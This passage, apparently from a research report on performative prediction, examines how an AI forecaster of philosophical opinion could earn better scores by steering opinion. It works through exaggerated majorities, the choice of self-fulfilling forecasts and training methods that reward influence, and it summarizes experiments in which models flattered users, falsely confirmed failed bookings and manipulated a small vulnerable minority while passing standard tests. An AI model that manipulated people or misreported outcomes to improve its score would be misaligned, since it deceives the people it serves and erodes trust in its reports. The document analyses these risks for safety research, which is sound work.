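A careful developer would notice ten misses in the same direction. If w is 0.4 and the developer corrects each forecast by the size of the last miss, the bias shrinks from 5 points to 2, then 0.8, and opinion rises by about 3.3 points in total instead of continuing to climb. But the correction does not return opinion to the original 60%. If the developer steps in only after opinion has reached 80%, an unbiased forecast of 80% will be exactly right and keep opinion there. The same is true at every other level.

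Waiting for opinion to settle makes this worse. If the developer publishes 90% in every round, opinion keeps moving towards 90%, so the first forecast is off by 18 points, the second by 10.8 and the fifth by 2.3. Brown and colleagues judge a model by its long-run loss, measured once opinion has settled around it, and by that measure every forecast in this example is perfect.

Hardt's result does not help here either, because it needs a stable signal that the model does not affect. When the opinion that results from each forecast becomes the baseline for the next, no part of later opinion is independent of past forecasts. Real opinion probably lies between this case and full recovery. Some philosophers will keep a view they adopted because of a forecast, while others will return to the arguments and change their minds.

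### Training language models on influenced text

A language model developer may retrain on text that earlier models wrote or influenced, even without collecting surveys. Hardt applies the theory to a simplified version of this process, with unlimited data and perfect training. In each round, the developer mixes fresh text with text from the latest model. If a share λ comes from the model, each round multiplies the model's distance from the fresh text by λ. Even a small, steady supply of fresh text therefore eventually removes the effect of the starting point, while a model retrained with no fresh text stays where it started.

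Recovery is much slower if the developer keeps all the old text, because each round's fresh text is then a smaller share of the total than the last round's was. If a tenth of the text added each round is fresh, halving the remaining distance eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed.

In this theory, "fresh" text has to be independent of the model. An essay that a philosopher writes after being persuaded by an AI forecast is human writing, but it is not independent. Filtering out machine-written text would therefore not keep the forecast's influence out of the training data.

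Users' preferences can change along with the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) covers a loop in which users choose their favourites among a model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on those choices, and users' tastes move towards what it now produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues proved that without outside data, an option with a large enough early advantage eventually takes over completely. With enough outside data, the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

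Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when they preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of each training batch came from the original images, the mix stayed close to even in both cases. The original images stayed the same throughout, whereas a developer retraining a model on philosophical opinions would need a source of new opinions that the AI had not influenced.

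*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies beliefs instead of preferences. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own observations and an AI system's advice, while the AI system learns from people's beliefs. Each side treats the other as an independent source, so people count the same evidence again when it returns to them in the AI system's advice.

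Qiu and colleagues proved that the group fails to reach the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the AI system's belief. With 100 people, the group fails if both weights are just above 0.1. People keep making new observations, but the evidence recycled between them and the AI system grows faster. The researchers acknowledge that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and that fact-checking may weaken this feedback loop.

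They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people who repeatedly consulted an authority about four controversial topics. Another copy played the authority, which took its beliefs from the group. On every topic, the group ended up close to one extreme. But language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, particularly when their instructions describe how much to trust it.

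Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 users and OpenAI's GPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards each of the three times the site switched to a newer version of a model. Over the longer term, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed towards a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary because they do not know why the drops occurred and could not rule out every other change at the time as the cause.

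## Why can steering opinion earn a better score than describing it?

When a developer retrains a model after each survey, its forecasts follow opinion. A forecaster that understood how philosophers react could instead work out where each possible forecast would lead and publish the one with the best expected score. Under the usual scoring rules, a weather forecaster does best by being honest, but a trusted forecaster of opinion can sometimes do better by exaggerating. This incentive doesn't settle whether training would produce such a forecaster.

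### Why honesty pays when forecasts change nothing

The best-known scoring rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system", or announcing whatever would score well instead of what they expected. Under his rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who says 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Brier added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, which doubles these figures but does not change which forecast is best.

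Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Brier's rule and the logarithmic rule are both strictly proper. The logarithmic rule's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, and developers also use this rule to train language models on text. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, points out that such rules suit training because the score can be computed from the forecast and the outcome alone, without the true probability.

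For Brier's rule, the proof of honesty is short. Let p be the probability of a yes and r the forecast. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the answer is yes and r² if it is no, so on average it is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right measures the forecast's inaccuracy. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and equals 0.25 when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. If p is fixed, the forecaster cannot change the second term and minimizes the first by reporting r = p.

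The proof therefore assumes that the forecast doesn't change p. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this assumption stated in a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, though most later work leaves it unstated. If philosophers react to the forecast, p becomes f(r), and the second term becomes f(r)(1 − f(r)). The forecaster can then reduce that term by publishing a forecast that splits opinion less evenly.

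Brier's data show how much a forecaster's score depends on the predictability of the outcomes. His paper lists ten real forecasts from a period when it rained on three occasions out of ten, and they score 0.19 on his doubled scale. An unskilled forecaster who gave a 10% chance every day in a place where it rained one day in ten would have scored slightly better, at 0.18. Gneiting and Raftery therefore urge care in comparing scores from different places or seasons. A trusted forecaster of philosophical opinion might make opinion easier to predict by influencing it, whereas a weather forecaster cannot make the climate drier by predicting less rain.

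### Exaggerating the majority

The previous section gave an example on the straight line with b = 0.6 and w = 0.4. If the developer scores the forecast on individual philosophers' yes-or-no answers, 80% earns a slightly lower average penalty than the accurate 60%. The formula for the penalty shows why. With f(r) = 0.36 + 0.4r, it is

f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r² = f(r) − 2r f(r) + r² = 0.36 − 0.32r + 0.2r²

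The penalty is lowest at r = 0.8, where its slope, −0.32 + 0.4r, equals zero. The result is then 68%, so the forecast misses by 12 points, which adds 0.0144 to the penalty. But the more lopsided split reduces the unpredictability from 0.24 to 0.2176, and this reduction of 0.0224 is larger than the amount added by the miss.

The advantage is slight here but grows quickly with influence. The table shows the best forecast for a 60% baseline at different influence weights. The accurate forecast of 60% has a penalty of 0.24 in every row.

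| Influence weight | Best forecast | Resulting acceptance | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.25% | 60.1% | 0.2399 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.2378 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 100% | 96% | 0.04 |

At w = 0.5, the average penalty simplifies to 0.3 − 0.1r, where r is the forecast. Raising the forecast therefore always lowers the penalty, and the best forecast is 100%, even though a fifth of philosophers still reject the claim. At w = 0.9, a forecast of 100% misses by only 4 points, and its penalty is a sixth of the honest forecast's.

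Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies the same straight line and gives a formula for the best forecast. If w is below one half, it is

b + w(2b − 1) / (2 − 4w)

with any result above 1 or below 0 cut off at those limits. The added term is positive when the baseline is above 50% and negative when it is below, so the forecaster exaggerates whichever side is already ahead. Chan also proves that, under any strictly proper rule, a small misstatement beats reporting the baseline unless the baseline is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. This remains true even if the forecaster risks a fine when an audit uncovers the misstatement, though a large fine makes the best misstatement smaller.

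When forecasts strongly influence opinion, a tiny difference in the baseline can decide where opinion ends up. Suppose w is 0.9. If 51% of philosophers would accept the claim without a forecast, the best forecast is 100%, and 95.1% end up accepting it. If 49% would accept it, the best forecast is 0%, and 4.9% end up accepting it. A passing fashion could account for the 2-point difference in the baseline. The truth of the claim affects the calculation only through the baseline, so if most philosophers start out wrong, the forecaster earns its score by leading more of them to the wrong view.

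Exaggeration no longer improves the score if confident forecasts provoke resistance. In a second model of Chan's, extreme forecasts push the outcome back towards an even split, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home on election day. If the baseline is 80%, the accurate forecast is about 73%, but the forecast with the best score is about 68%, after which 76% accept the claim. The forecaster now understates the majority because a milder forecast provokes less resistance, and the profession again ends up more lopsided than it would have after the accurate forecast.

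### Choosing among accurate forecasts

In these examples, an observer could notice the miss by comparing the forecast with the survey. On the bandwagon curve, the forecaster can steer opinion and still be accurate. The three accurate forecasts there were 20%, 46.25% and 90%, and their average penalties, scored on one random philosopher, are 0.16, about 0.249 and 0.09. No forecast has a lower average penalty than the 90% forecast, so the forecaster publishes 90% and is exactly right, even if only 30% would have accepted the claim without a forecast.

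If the numbers were swapped, so that 10 philosophers in every 100 always accepted the claim and 20 always rejected it, the outer fixed points would be 10% and 80%, and 10% would have the lowest penalty. Whether the forecaster led 90% of philosophers to accept the claim or to reject it would therefore depend on which stubborn minority was larger.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that every strictly proper scoring rule favors some fixed points over others. Under any such rule, the expected score of an accurate forecast is a convex function of the probability, so its graph is bowl-shaped, with its highest points at the edges. For a yes-or-no question, the best-scoring fixed point is therefore always the highest or the lowest.

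Sometimes the score doesn't determine which forecast an oracle should announce. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will also read the answer, and 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate if announced. Brier's rule gives 10% and 90% the same expected penalty, 0.09. An oracle that picks one of them is choosing between likely failure and likely success on grounds that weren't part of the question. Heitzig worries less about the oracle's influence than about this freedom to choose, because it is one way a hidden goal, such as a preference for worlds that are easier to predict, could affect the answer.

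A forecaster may also be able to choose which of its forecasts are tested. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from earlier work on decision-making that can be applied to a foundation choosing between two research programmes. The first has a 50% chance of producing agreement and the second has a 25% chance. The foundation asks for a forecast of each and funds the one with the higher figure. If the forecaster reports honestly, the foundation funds the first programme and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the foundation funds the second and the expected penalty falls to about 0.19. The forecast for the second programme is accurate, and the false forecast is never tested because the first programme isn't funded.

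In that example, the forecaster still has to be accurate about the programme that goes ahead, but Boeken and colleagues show that this isn't always the case. If the foundation switched to the less predictable programme whenever the forecasts were close to correct, the forecaster would do better by being wrong about both. For this reason, they prove, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee accuracy if the developer knows nothing about how people will respond.

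### Scoring the overall share

The developer in the 2040 example scored the forecast against the overall share instead. Without noise, the penalty is then (r − f(r))², with no unpredictability term. On the straight line, a forecast of 80% still has a penalty of 0.0144, but now with nothing to offset it. On the bandwagon curve, all three accurate forecasts score equally well, so the score no longer favors near-unanimity.

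If a survey polls n philosophers at random, sampling error adds f(r)(1 − f(r))/n to the average penalty, which is the earlier unpredictability term divided by the number of answers. For the straight line with w = 0.4 and a survey of 1,000 philosophers, this moves the best forecast only from 60% to about 60.01%. At that survey size, the influence weight w would have to be about 0.97 before 100% became the best forecast again.

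A larger survey gives less protection against steering on the bandwagon curve. With 1,000 answers, the average penalties at the three fixed points are about 0.00016, 0.00025 and 0.00009. These differences are tiny, but no loss of accuracy offsets them because all three forecasts are accurate. A forecaster that could calculate its expected score exactly would still choose 90%. In practice, larger errors elsewhere might overwhelm such a weak incentive.

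Other noise remains however many philosophers answer. Between the forecast and the survey, a new argument or a surprising experiment might shift the whole profession unpredictably. Suppose such events typically move opinion by 5 points when the profession is evenly split, but by only 3 points when 90% agree, because fewer people are wavering. Even an accurate forecast then has an average penalty of 0.0025 in the first case and 0.0009 in the second, so the score again favors near-unanimity. Boeken and colleagues show how to subtract an estimate of the sampling error, but their correction would not remove the error from these shifts, which move all the respondents together. If the shifts were equally large at every level of opinion, the score would no longer favor near-unanimity.

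The wording of the question also matters. If the developer asks for the probability that most philosophers will accept the claim in 2040, the outcome is a single yes or no, however many people take the survey. A forecaster that can push the share of philosophers who accept the claim far above or below 50% makes that outcome almost certain and can then predict it almost perfectly.

### Looking for a better rule

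Oesterheld and colleagues ask how inaccurate the best-scoring forecast can be, and whether a different proper scoring rule would solve the problem. They assume that the forecaster knows how people will react but the developer does not. They call a forecast honest if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have seen it.

Their first result is that the best-scoring forecast is normally dishonest. If a smooth reaction curve is drawn at random from a broad family, the probability that the best forecast is a fixed point somewhere between 0% and 100% is zero. For that to happen, either the curve must be exactly flat at the fixed point, so that a small misstatement has no effect on opinion, or the fixed point must be exactly where the rule gives an honest forecast its lowest expected score, which is 50% for Brier's rule. The bandwagon curve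 is one of the exceptions, because it is flat at 90%.

The paper also shows that, for a yes-or-no question under Brier's rule, the best-scoring forecast misses by no more than the slope of the reaction curve times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the worked example, this limit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which equals the 12-point miss found above. No forecast can be more than 50 points from the middle, so a slope of 0.4 can produce a miss of at most 20 points. A miss that large occurs when the baseline is two thirds, because the best-scoring forecast is then 100% and the result is 80%.

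The logarithmic rule does better, with a worst miss of about 9 points at the same slope. In the worked example, the best forecast under it is about 73%, which leads to acceptance of about 65%. Very confident forecasts are riskier under this rule because the penalty grows without limit as the probability assigned to the actual outcome approaches zero.

More generally, the miss is at most the slope of the reaction curve times the steepness of the rule's bowl, divided by the bowl's curvature. Steepness measures how much the forecaster gains by moving opinion, and curvature measures how much it loses by being inaccurate. A developer who knows the reaction curve's maximum slope can therefore look for a bowl whose curvature is large relative to its steepness everywhere. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a bowl whose steepness grows exponentially can make the miss as small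 as the developer likes.

The exponential rule has to penalize an error hundreds of times more heavily when the true share is near two thirds than when it is near one half to keep misses below one point for slopes up to 0.4. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in the other. They also prove that every proper rule that achieves the same accuracy has stakes that vary exponentially. A model trained with such a rule might learn to forecast badly where the stakes are low.

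The exponential rule also doesn't prevent steering between accurate forecasts. Because its expected score rises steadily with the share who accept the claim, a forecaster facing the bandwagon curve would still choose 90%. If the developer reversed the rule by treating rejection of the claim as the "yes", the forecaster would choose 20%. The seemingly technical choice of which answer counts as "yes" would then determine what most of the profession came to believe.

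This partial solution fails when there are three or more possible answers, as in a survey that lets philosophers accept a claim, reject it or remain undecided. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can then keep the forecast's error as small as the developer likes for every reaction of a given strength. With two answers, all possible forecasts lie on a line, and the rule can heavily penalize every misstatement along it. Three answers give a triangle of possible forecasts, in which those with equal expected scores form contour lines, like points of equal height on a map. The proof constructs a reaction in which moving the forecast along a contour shifts opinion to where scores are higher. The forecaster therefore gains by moving away from the accurate forecast, whichever proper rule the developer chooses.

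The remaining error could be small. When the reaction is weak, the proof guarantees only that the error is at least about 0.013 times the strength of the reaction, so a carefully designed rule might still be accurate enough for a survey.

Forecasts under Brier's rule were much less accurate than that in the researchers' simulations. They generated 1,000 random straight-line reactions for questions with five possible answers and completed the search for the best-scoring forecast in 948 cases. The average miss, measured as the straight-line distance between forecast and result with the five shares as coordinates, was 0.10. A forecaster would miss by roughly that much by overstating one answer by 7 points and understating another by 7. Half of the misses were between 0.04 and 0.14. Misses tended to be larger when the accurate forecast was more lopsided, and this mattered somewhat more than the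 strength of the reaction. Real people may not react in the ways the simulations assumed, and a real forecaster would not know their reactions exactly, so the figures only indicate what the incentive could produce.

In the simulations with two answers, the misses were largest when the slope was about one half. They were smaller at steeper slopes because strong influence shrinks the measured error. Likewise, in the earlier table, as w rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the miss falls from 20 points to 4, while the forecast's effect on acceptance grows from 20 points to 36.

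## Would the way AI models are trained teach them to steer opinion?

A model will learn to exaggerate the majority only if its training responds to the better score that exaggeration can earn. In the earlier example, 60% of philosophers would accept a claim if there were no forecast, the influence weight w is 0.4, and the developer scores the forecast on individual philosophers' answers. Depending on the training method, the model would learn to forecast either 60%, which is accurate, or 80%, which scores better.

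### Four ways to train a forecaster

A training method can reward influence only if the forecast can change the result that the developer compares it with. The table applies this test to four methods.

| Training method | What the developer compares the forecast with | Can influence improve the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting historical text | The words that actually came next | No |
| Reinforcement learning on past questions | An answer that was settled before training | No |
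| Reinforcement learning on live forecasts | The outcome after people have read the forecast | Yes |
| Choosing among model versions | Each version's record while people were using it | Yes |

Developers begin by training a language model to predict existing text. After each prediction, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates which small change to the model's parameters would have brought the prediction closer to the real text, and makes that change. The calculation treats the text as fixed, and would treat new survey results the same way. Gradient descent therefore doesn't move the model away from the stable forecast of 60%, because the calculation doesn't account for how a higher forecast would have changed the survey answers.

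Developers use reinforcement learning, a method of trial and reward, to train models in mathematics and programming. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to more than 2,100 questions from the betting site Polymarket whose answers were already known. The model searched the web, with filters to block anything published after each question's cutoff date, and was rewarded according to the Brier scoring rule. It slightly outperformed Claude Opus 4.5, a larger commercial model, at about a twentieth of the running cost. Questions with known answers are plentiful because a language model can write them from old news articles. *AlphaBet* used 52,183 of them in one comparison.

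A forecast cannot influence an event that has already happened, but training on past questions can reward a model for finding leaked answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a web search for "January 6th" restricted to documents from 2020. The results were unusually closely connected to US politics, which hinted at the 2021 attack on the Capitol. Past outcomes also include people's reactions to earlier forecasts, so a model can learn from them how forecasts influence opinion, even though this training does not reward the model's own forecasts for influencing it.

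Live forecasts remove this barrier, but whether training then rewards steering depends on how the forecasts are scored. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), the model makes four forecasts of each event, and training favours those that score better than the group's average once the outcome is known. Suppose a developer did this for a survey of philosophers, published one of the four forecasts, and scored them all against the same result. If the published forecast made opinion more one-sided, all four would benefit equally, so training would not favour the published forecast for causing the change. On the straight line, the model would still move towards 60%.

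Now suppose the developer publishes one forecast on each of many similar questions and compares the scores across questions. Each forecast's score then reflects the full benefit of its own effect on opinion. Forecasts somewhat above 60% score better on average, so training gradually moves the model's forecasts to 80%. The same would happen if each attempt had its own audience, as when a chatbot gives different answers to different users.

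Some researchers want models to keep learning while people use them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes extracting lessons from a model's experience after release, and notes that feedback in real use is usually written rather than a numerical score. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model by comparing its original answer with what it would have said if it had already seen the user's reply. If philosophers often replied that an argument had changed their minds, such methods might reinforce persuasive answers without any survey. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) treats systems that keep updating themselves in this way as a case of performative prediction.

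A developer can also reward influence without training any model on live results, by releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best record. Suppose version A forecasts 70% and everybody reads it, while version B forecasts the correct baseline of 60% and nobody reads it. If w is 0.4, the result is 64%, so A misses by 6 points and B by 4. If w is 0.6, the result is 66%, and the developer keeps A. In this example, A has the smaller error whenever w is above one half, even though B was right about the baseline. Customers could reward influence in the same way by moving to the company whose forecasts had come true most often.

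### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI researcher, explored these possibilities in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a machine that learns to predict anything. An intern worries that if several predictions would each come true once announced, the machine will have to choose among them. A mathematician replies that the learning algorithm only moves the machine's predictions towards what it has observed, so they might keep cycling without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the machine's internal parts to traders in a prediction market, who could profit by causing events that their rivals failed to foresee. Demski later explained that he didn't intend the characters to be reliable guides, and that he wrote the ending partly to show that none of them had got it right.

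In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that learning algorithms have no special awareness of themselves. A model may find information about an influential forecasting machine in its data, but it treats that machine like any other object. Maxwell offered the prize for a clear account of how such a system could go wrong. One commenter replied that if the machine's predictions affected the data used to score it, training would favour versions that found self-fulfilling predictions, whether or not they started out self-aware. Maxwell had been thinking of training on a fixed dataset, and the commenter of training on live predictions, so most of their disagreement was about the training method.

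Another commenter showed that a system can drift towards self-fulfilling forecasts without being aware of its influence or rewarded for it. Suppose a forecast of A comes true 99% of the time and a forecast of B always comes true. The system assumes its forecasts have no effect, and announces each outcome as often as it expects that outcome to happen. If it begins by announcing A and B equally often, B happens 50.5% of the time, so the system starts announcing B slightly more. If it fully adjusts after each large batch of forecasts, it will announce B about 82% of the time after 100 batches, and eventually almost always.

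*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a model trained only on historical data and then asked about the future. Its predictions never influenced the training data, so training gave it no incentive to take its own influence into account. Training also gave it no incentive to ignore that influence, because the data contained no cases in which its predictions should have influenced events and didn't. How it answers a question about 2040 therefore depends on how it generalizes. Its training text contains many examples of people considering how others will react to a forecast, and it might apply the same reasoning to its own answer.

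A model that tried to maximize its accuracy might look for a forecast that would still be right after philosophers had read it. There are three such forecasts on the bandwagon curve. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers it plausible that some models will try to maximize their accuracy, though it doesn't assume that models generally will. It also warns that people's judgement may be a poor safeguard. Readers would resist a forecast that led to an obviously bad outcome, so the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good to them.

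A model might also learn to search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score. Hudson (2025) suggests this in *Joint Scoring Rules* as one of four ways a predictor could begin to exploit its influence, even though no gradient runs through the effect of its forecasts. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Gradient descent would push the forecast back and forth across 70%, so these patients would get extra care some of the time. A model that chose the forecast with the best expected score would always predict exactly 70%, so these patients would never get extra care and 90% of them would die.

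### An experiment on hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether the choice of training method alone could make a system exploit its influence. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data caused by the algorithm's own behaviour, and call an incentive hidden if the system acts as though it didn't exist.

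In the simplest test, a system repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. The system can therefore make its next task easier by giving a worse prediction now.

Systems trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never sacrificed accuracy to make the next round easier. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the systems often did make that trade. The scoring rule had not changed, but copies that happened to make their own future rounds easier were less likely to be replaced.

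A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gives a better reward in the current round but a worse one in the next. The researchers rewarded the systems only for the current round, so they expected defection. The systems did defect under ordinary training, but they often cooperated under population-based training.

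Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, also did this in three out of five runs without any selection between copies. In those runs, it cooperated 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it usually cooperated just after having cooperated, when rewards were higher. This led it to overestimate the value of cooperating. A developer therefore can't rule out steering just by rewarding each forecast separately. If a model's earlier forecasts have already made opinion more predictable, its latest forecast may get credit for the improvement.

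The researchers also simulated a news site that predicted which articles users would click. Seeing an article made users more interested in its subject, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. The site therefore changed its audience however the researchers trained it. With population-based training, though, it became accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weak forecasters might not show the problem. Moving systems between separate environments greatly reduced the behaviour in the two simple tests but didn't work on the news site.

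These experiments used very small systems in environments built to contain the incentive. They show that selection can favour influence that gradient descent does not reinforce, but they don't show how often this would happen with a large language model and real readers.

### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied language models rewarded by the users they talked to. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its answers a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers retrained the model on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

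Within a few rounds, the model learned to agree with users' political opinions, however extreme, and to encourage simulated therapy patients who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false confirmations, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking.

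The closest parallel to steering opinion was a case in which simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It changed what users did because this raised its score, and a forecaster that changed philosophers' views to match its forecast would also be influencing people to score better. The researchers acknowledge that this set-up was unrealistic.

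They also tested a case where only 2% of the simulated therapy patients would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. A model trained on philosophers' reactions might likewise treat an undecided graduate student differently from a professor with settled views, and a check on its average behaviour could miss this.

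No real people took part in these experiments. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues that found similar but lower-stakes effects with human raters. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* later trained on real conversations from WildChat and reported better results on standard benchmarks, with no loss of other abilities. That is encouraging, but the 2024 experiments showed that a model can do well on general tests while manipulating a small minority. The later paper's method learns from what users write, not from their ratings, so the 2024 results may not apply to it.

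### Is the reward too late to matter?

The strongest objection to this concern is that philosophical consensus takes decades to form. If a developer releases a model in 2027 and learns in 2040 how accurate its forecasts were, the model will be long obsolete before it can be rewarded for them. Current training uses much shorter timescales. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used 680 questions in its reinforcement learning stage, including some from public prediction markets, and the questions that the researchers wrote themselves had answers within three to seven days.

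The objection is convincing if the developer waits until 2040. But the developer also can't reward accuracy until then, so anyone who wants to train a forecaster of philosophical opinion needs a faster reward. Whether that reward also encourages steering depends on what the developer uses in place of the 2040 survey.

A yearly survey would be the most direct replacement, but at 100 questions a year it would take almost seven years to supply 680 results. This scarcity gives less protection as the model becomes more influential, because a more influential model could learn to steer from fewer results. Suppose that every question has a baseline of 60% and the developer scores each forecast against one randomly chosen philosopher's answer. If w is 0.4, it would take about 5,500 questions at each forecast to distinguish the small advantage of forecasting 80% instead of 60% from chance. If w is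 0.9, forecasting 100% does so much better than forecasting 60% that about five questions at each would be enough. Scoring each forecast against more philosophers would reduce the number of questions needed when w is 0.4.

Polls of the public could provide results within days, and developers could run thousands of them. In that time, a forecast could affect the results through deference or persuasion, but hardly through research funding or the training of later models. Training would reward whatever changed people's answers by the end of the week, even if the change wore off within a month. A model that learned to change answers this way could use the same techniques in its forecasts for 2040.

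It is uncertain whether the habit would carry over. *Conditioning Predictive Models* questions whether training on short-range predictions leads straightforwardly to good long-range ones, and the same doubt applies to steering. When Williams and colleagues extended their conversations to as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. But harmful habits that their models learned in one situation consistently appeared in similar situations and often in quite different ones.

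A developer could avoid surveys by asking AI judges to imitate the philosophers of 2040. If the judges never see the forecast or its arguments, the forecast can't influence them, and the method resembles training on past questions. Training would then reward the model for agreeing with the judges, who may be wrong about future philosophers. If the judges read the arguments, the model can improve its score by persuading them. This would resemble the experiments with simulated users, in which the model learned to exploit the weaknesses of another language model. Arguments that work on an AI judge may not work on people, but a judge that imitates philosophers well is more likely to share their weaknesses.

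*Recursive forecasting*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes another way to avoid the wait, which is to reward each forecast partly for how well it predicts the next one. A 2027 forecast for 2040 could earn its reward in 2028, when the model makes a new forecast for the same date, and so on until the survey takes place. Redwood Research argues that the best strategy is still to predict the final result, because each later forecaster has the same incentive to correct mistakes.

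Redwood Research also considers what would happen if all the forecasters shared a known bias, such as optimism. Each would expect the next to be biased too, so the bias could build up along the chain. If each yearly forecaster from 2027 to 2039 added one point to the figure it expected next, the first forecast would be 13 points too high. Redwood Research expects actual training to correct this quickly by penalizing biased forecasts at every step. But until the survey takes place, a forecast can only be compared with other forecasts, so the correction would have to come from practice on questions whose answers are known sooner.

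Publishing the forecasts would create a further problem. If the 2027 forecast persuaded some philosophers, an accurate 2028 forecast would reflect that change and be closer to the 2027 figure. After only one year, the 2027 forecast would then score better because of its influence, even though the survey was still 12 years away.

### Whether anyone has observed it

There appears to be no published case of a language model steering real people's opinions to improve its forecasting score, but researchers are aware of the risk. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), which argues for training AI forecasters on a much larger scale, lists self-fulfilling predictions among the challenges.

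Hudson came closest to demonstrating this behaviour in a forecaster. In a toy environment that rewarded influence, predictors learned to manipulate outcomes, and Hudson then tested ways to train them not to. Together with the earlier experiments, this result makes it likely that a model would learn to steer opinion if it had enough influence, frequent feedback and a reward that depended on the results of its own forecasts.

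The lack of a real case is only weak evidence that steering is unlikely. Most outcome-based training of forecasters uses questions that are already settled, or events such as elections and sports matches that a research model's unpublished forecasts cannot affect. A model trained this way has had no opportunity to learn that influencing opinion can improve its score. It could learn this if a developer published the forecasts of a widely trusted model, measured opinion soon afterwards and trained the model on the results.

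## How much do AI answers and reports of agreement change people's minds?

A forecaster gains from steering only if people respond to its forecasts, and the examples so far have assumed how strongly they respond. Researchers have measured how far people's views move after they argue with an AI model, take its advice, write with its help or learn what experts think. In most of these experiments, the participants were members of the public who gave their views again in the same session. The results give rough values for the influence weight w, which range from almost zero to about a third.

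### Arguments from an AI model

The largest experiments tested open attempts to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 UK adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to argue for one side. The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved participants an average of nearly 12 points toward its side, compared with people who had no such conversation. This average could reflect small shifts by many people, so it doesn't mean that 12 more people in every hundred accepted the statement.

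A published forecast with two pages of reasons is more like a written message than a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word message written by an AI model, which shifted their views by about 7 points. Conversations with the same models were 41% to 52% more persuasive than the message. Asking a chatbot about a forecast may therefore influence philosophers more than only reading the forecast.

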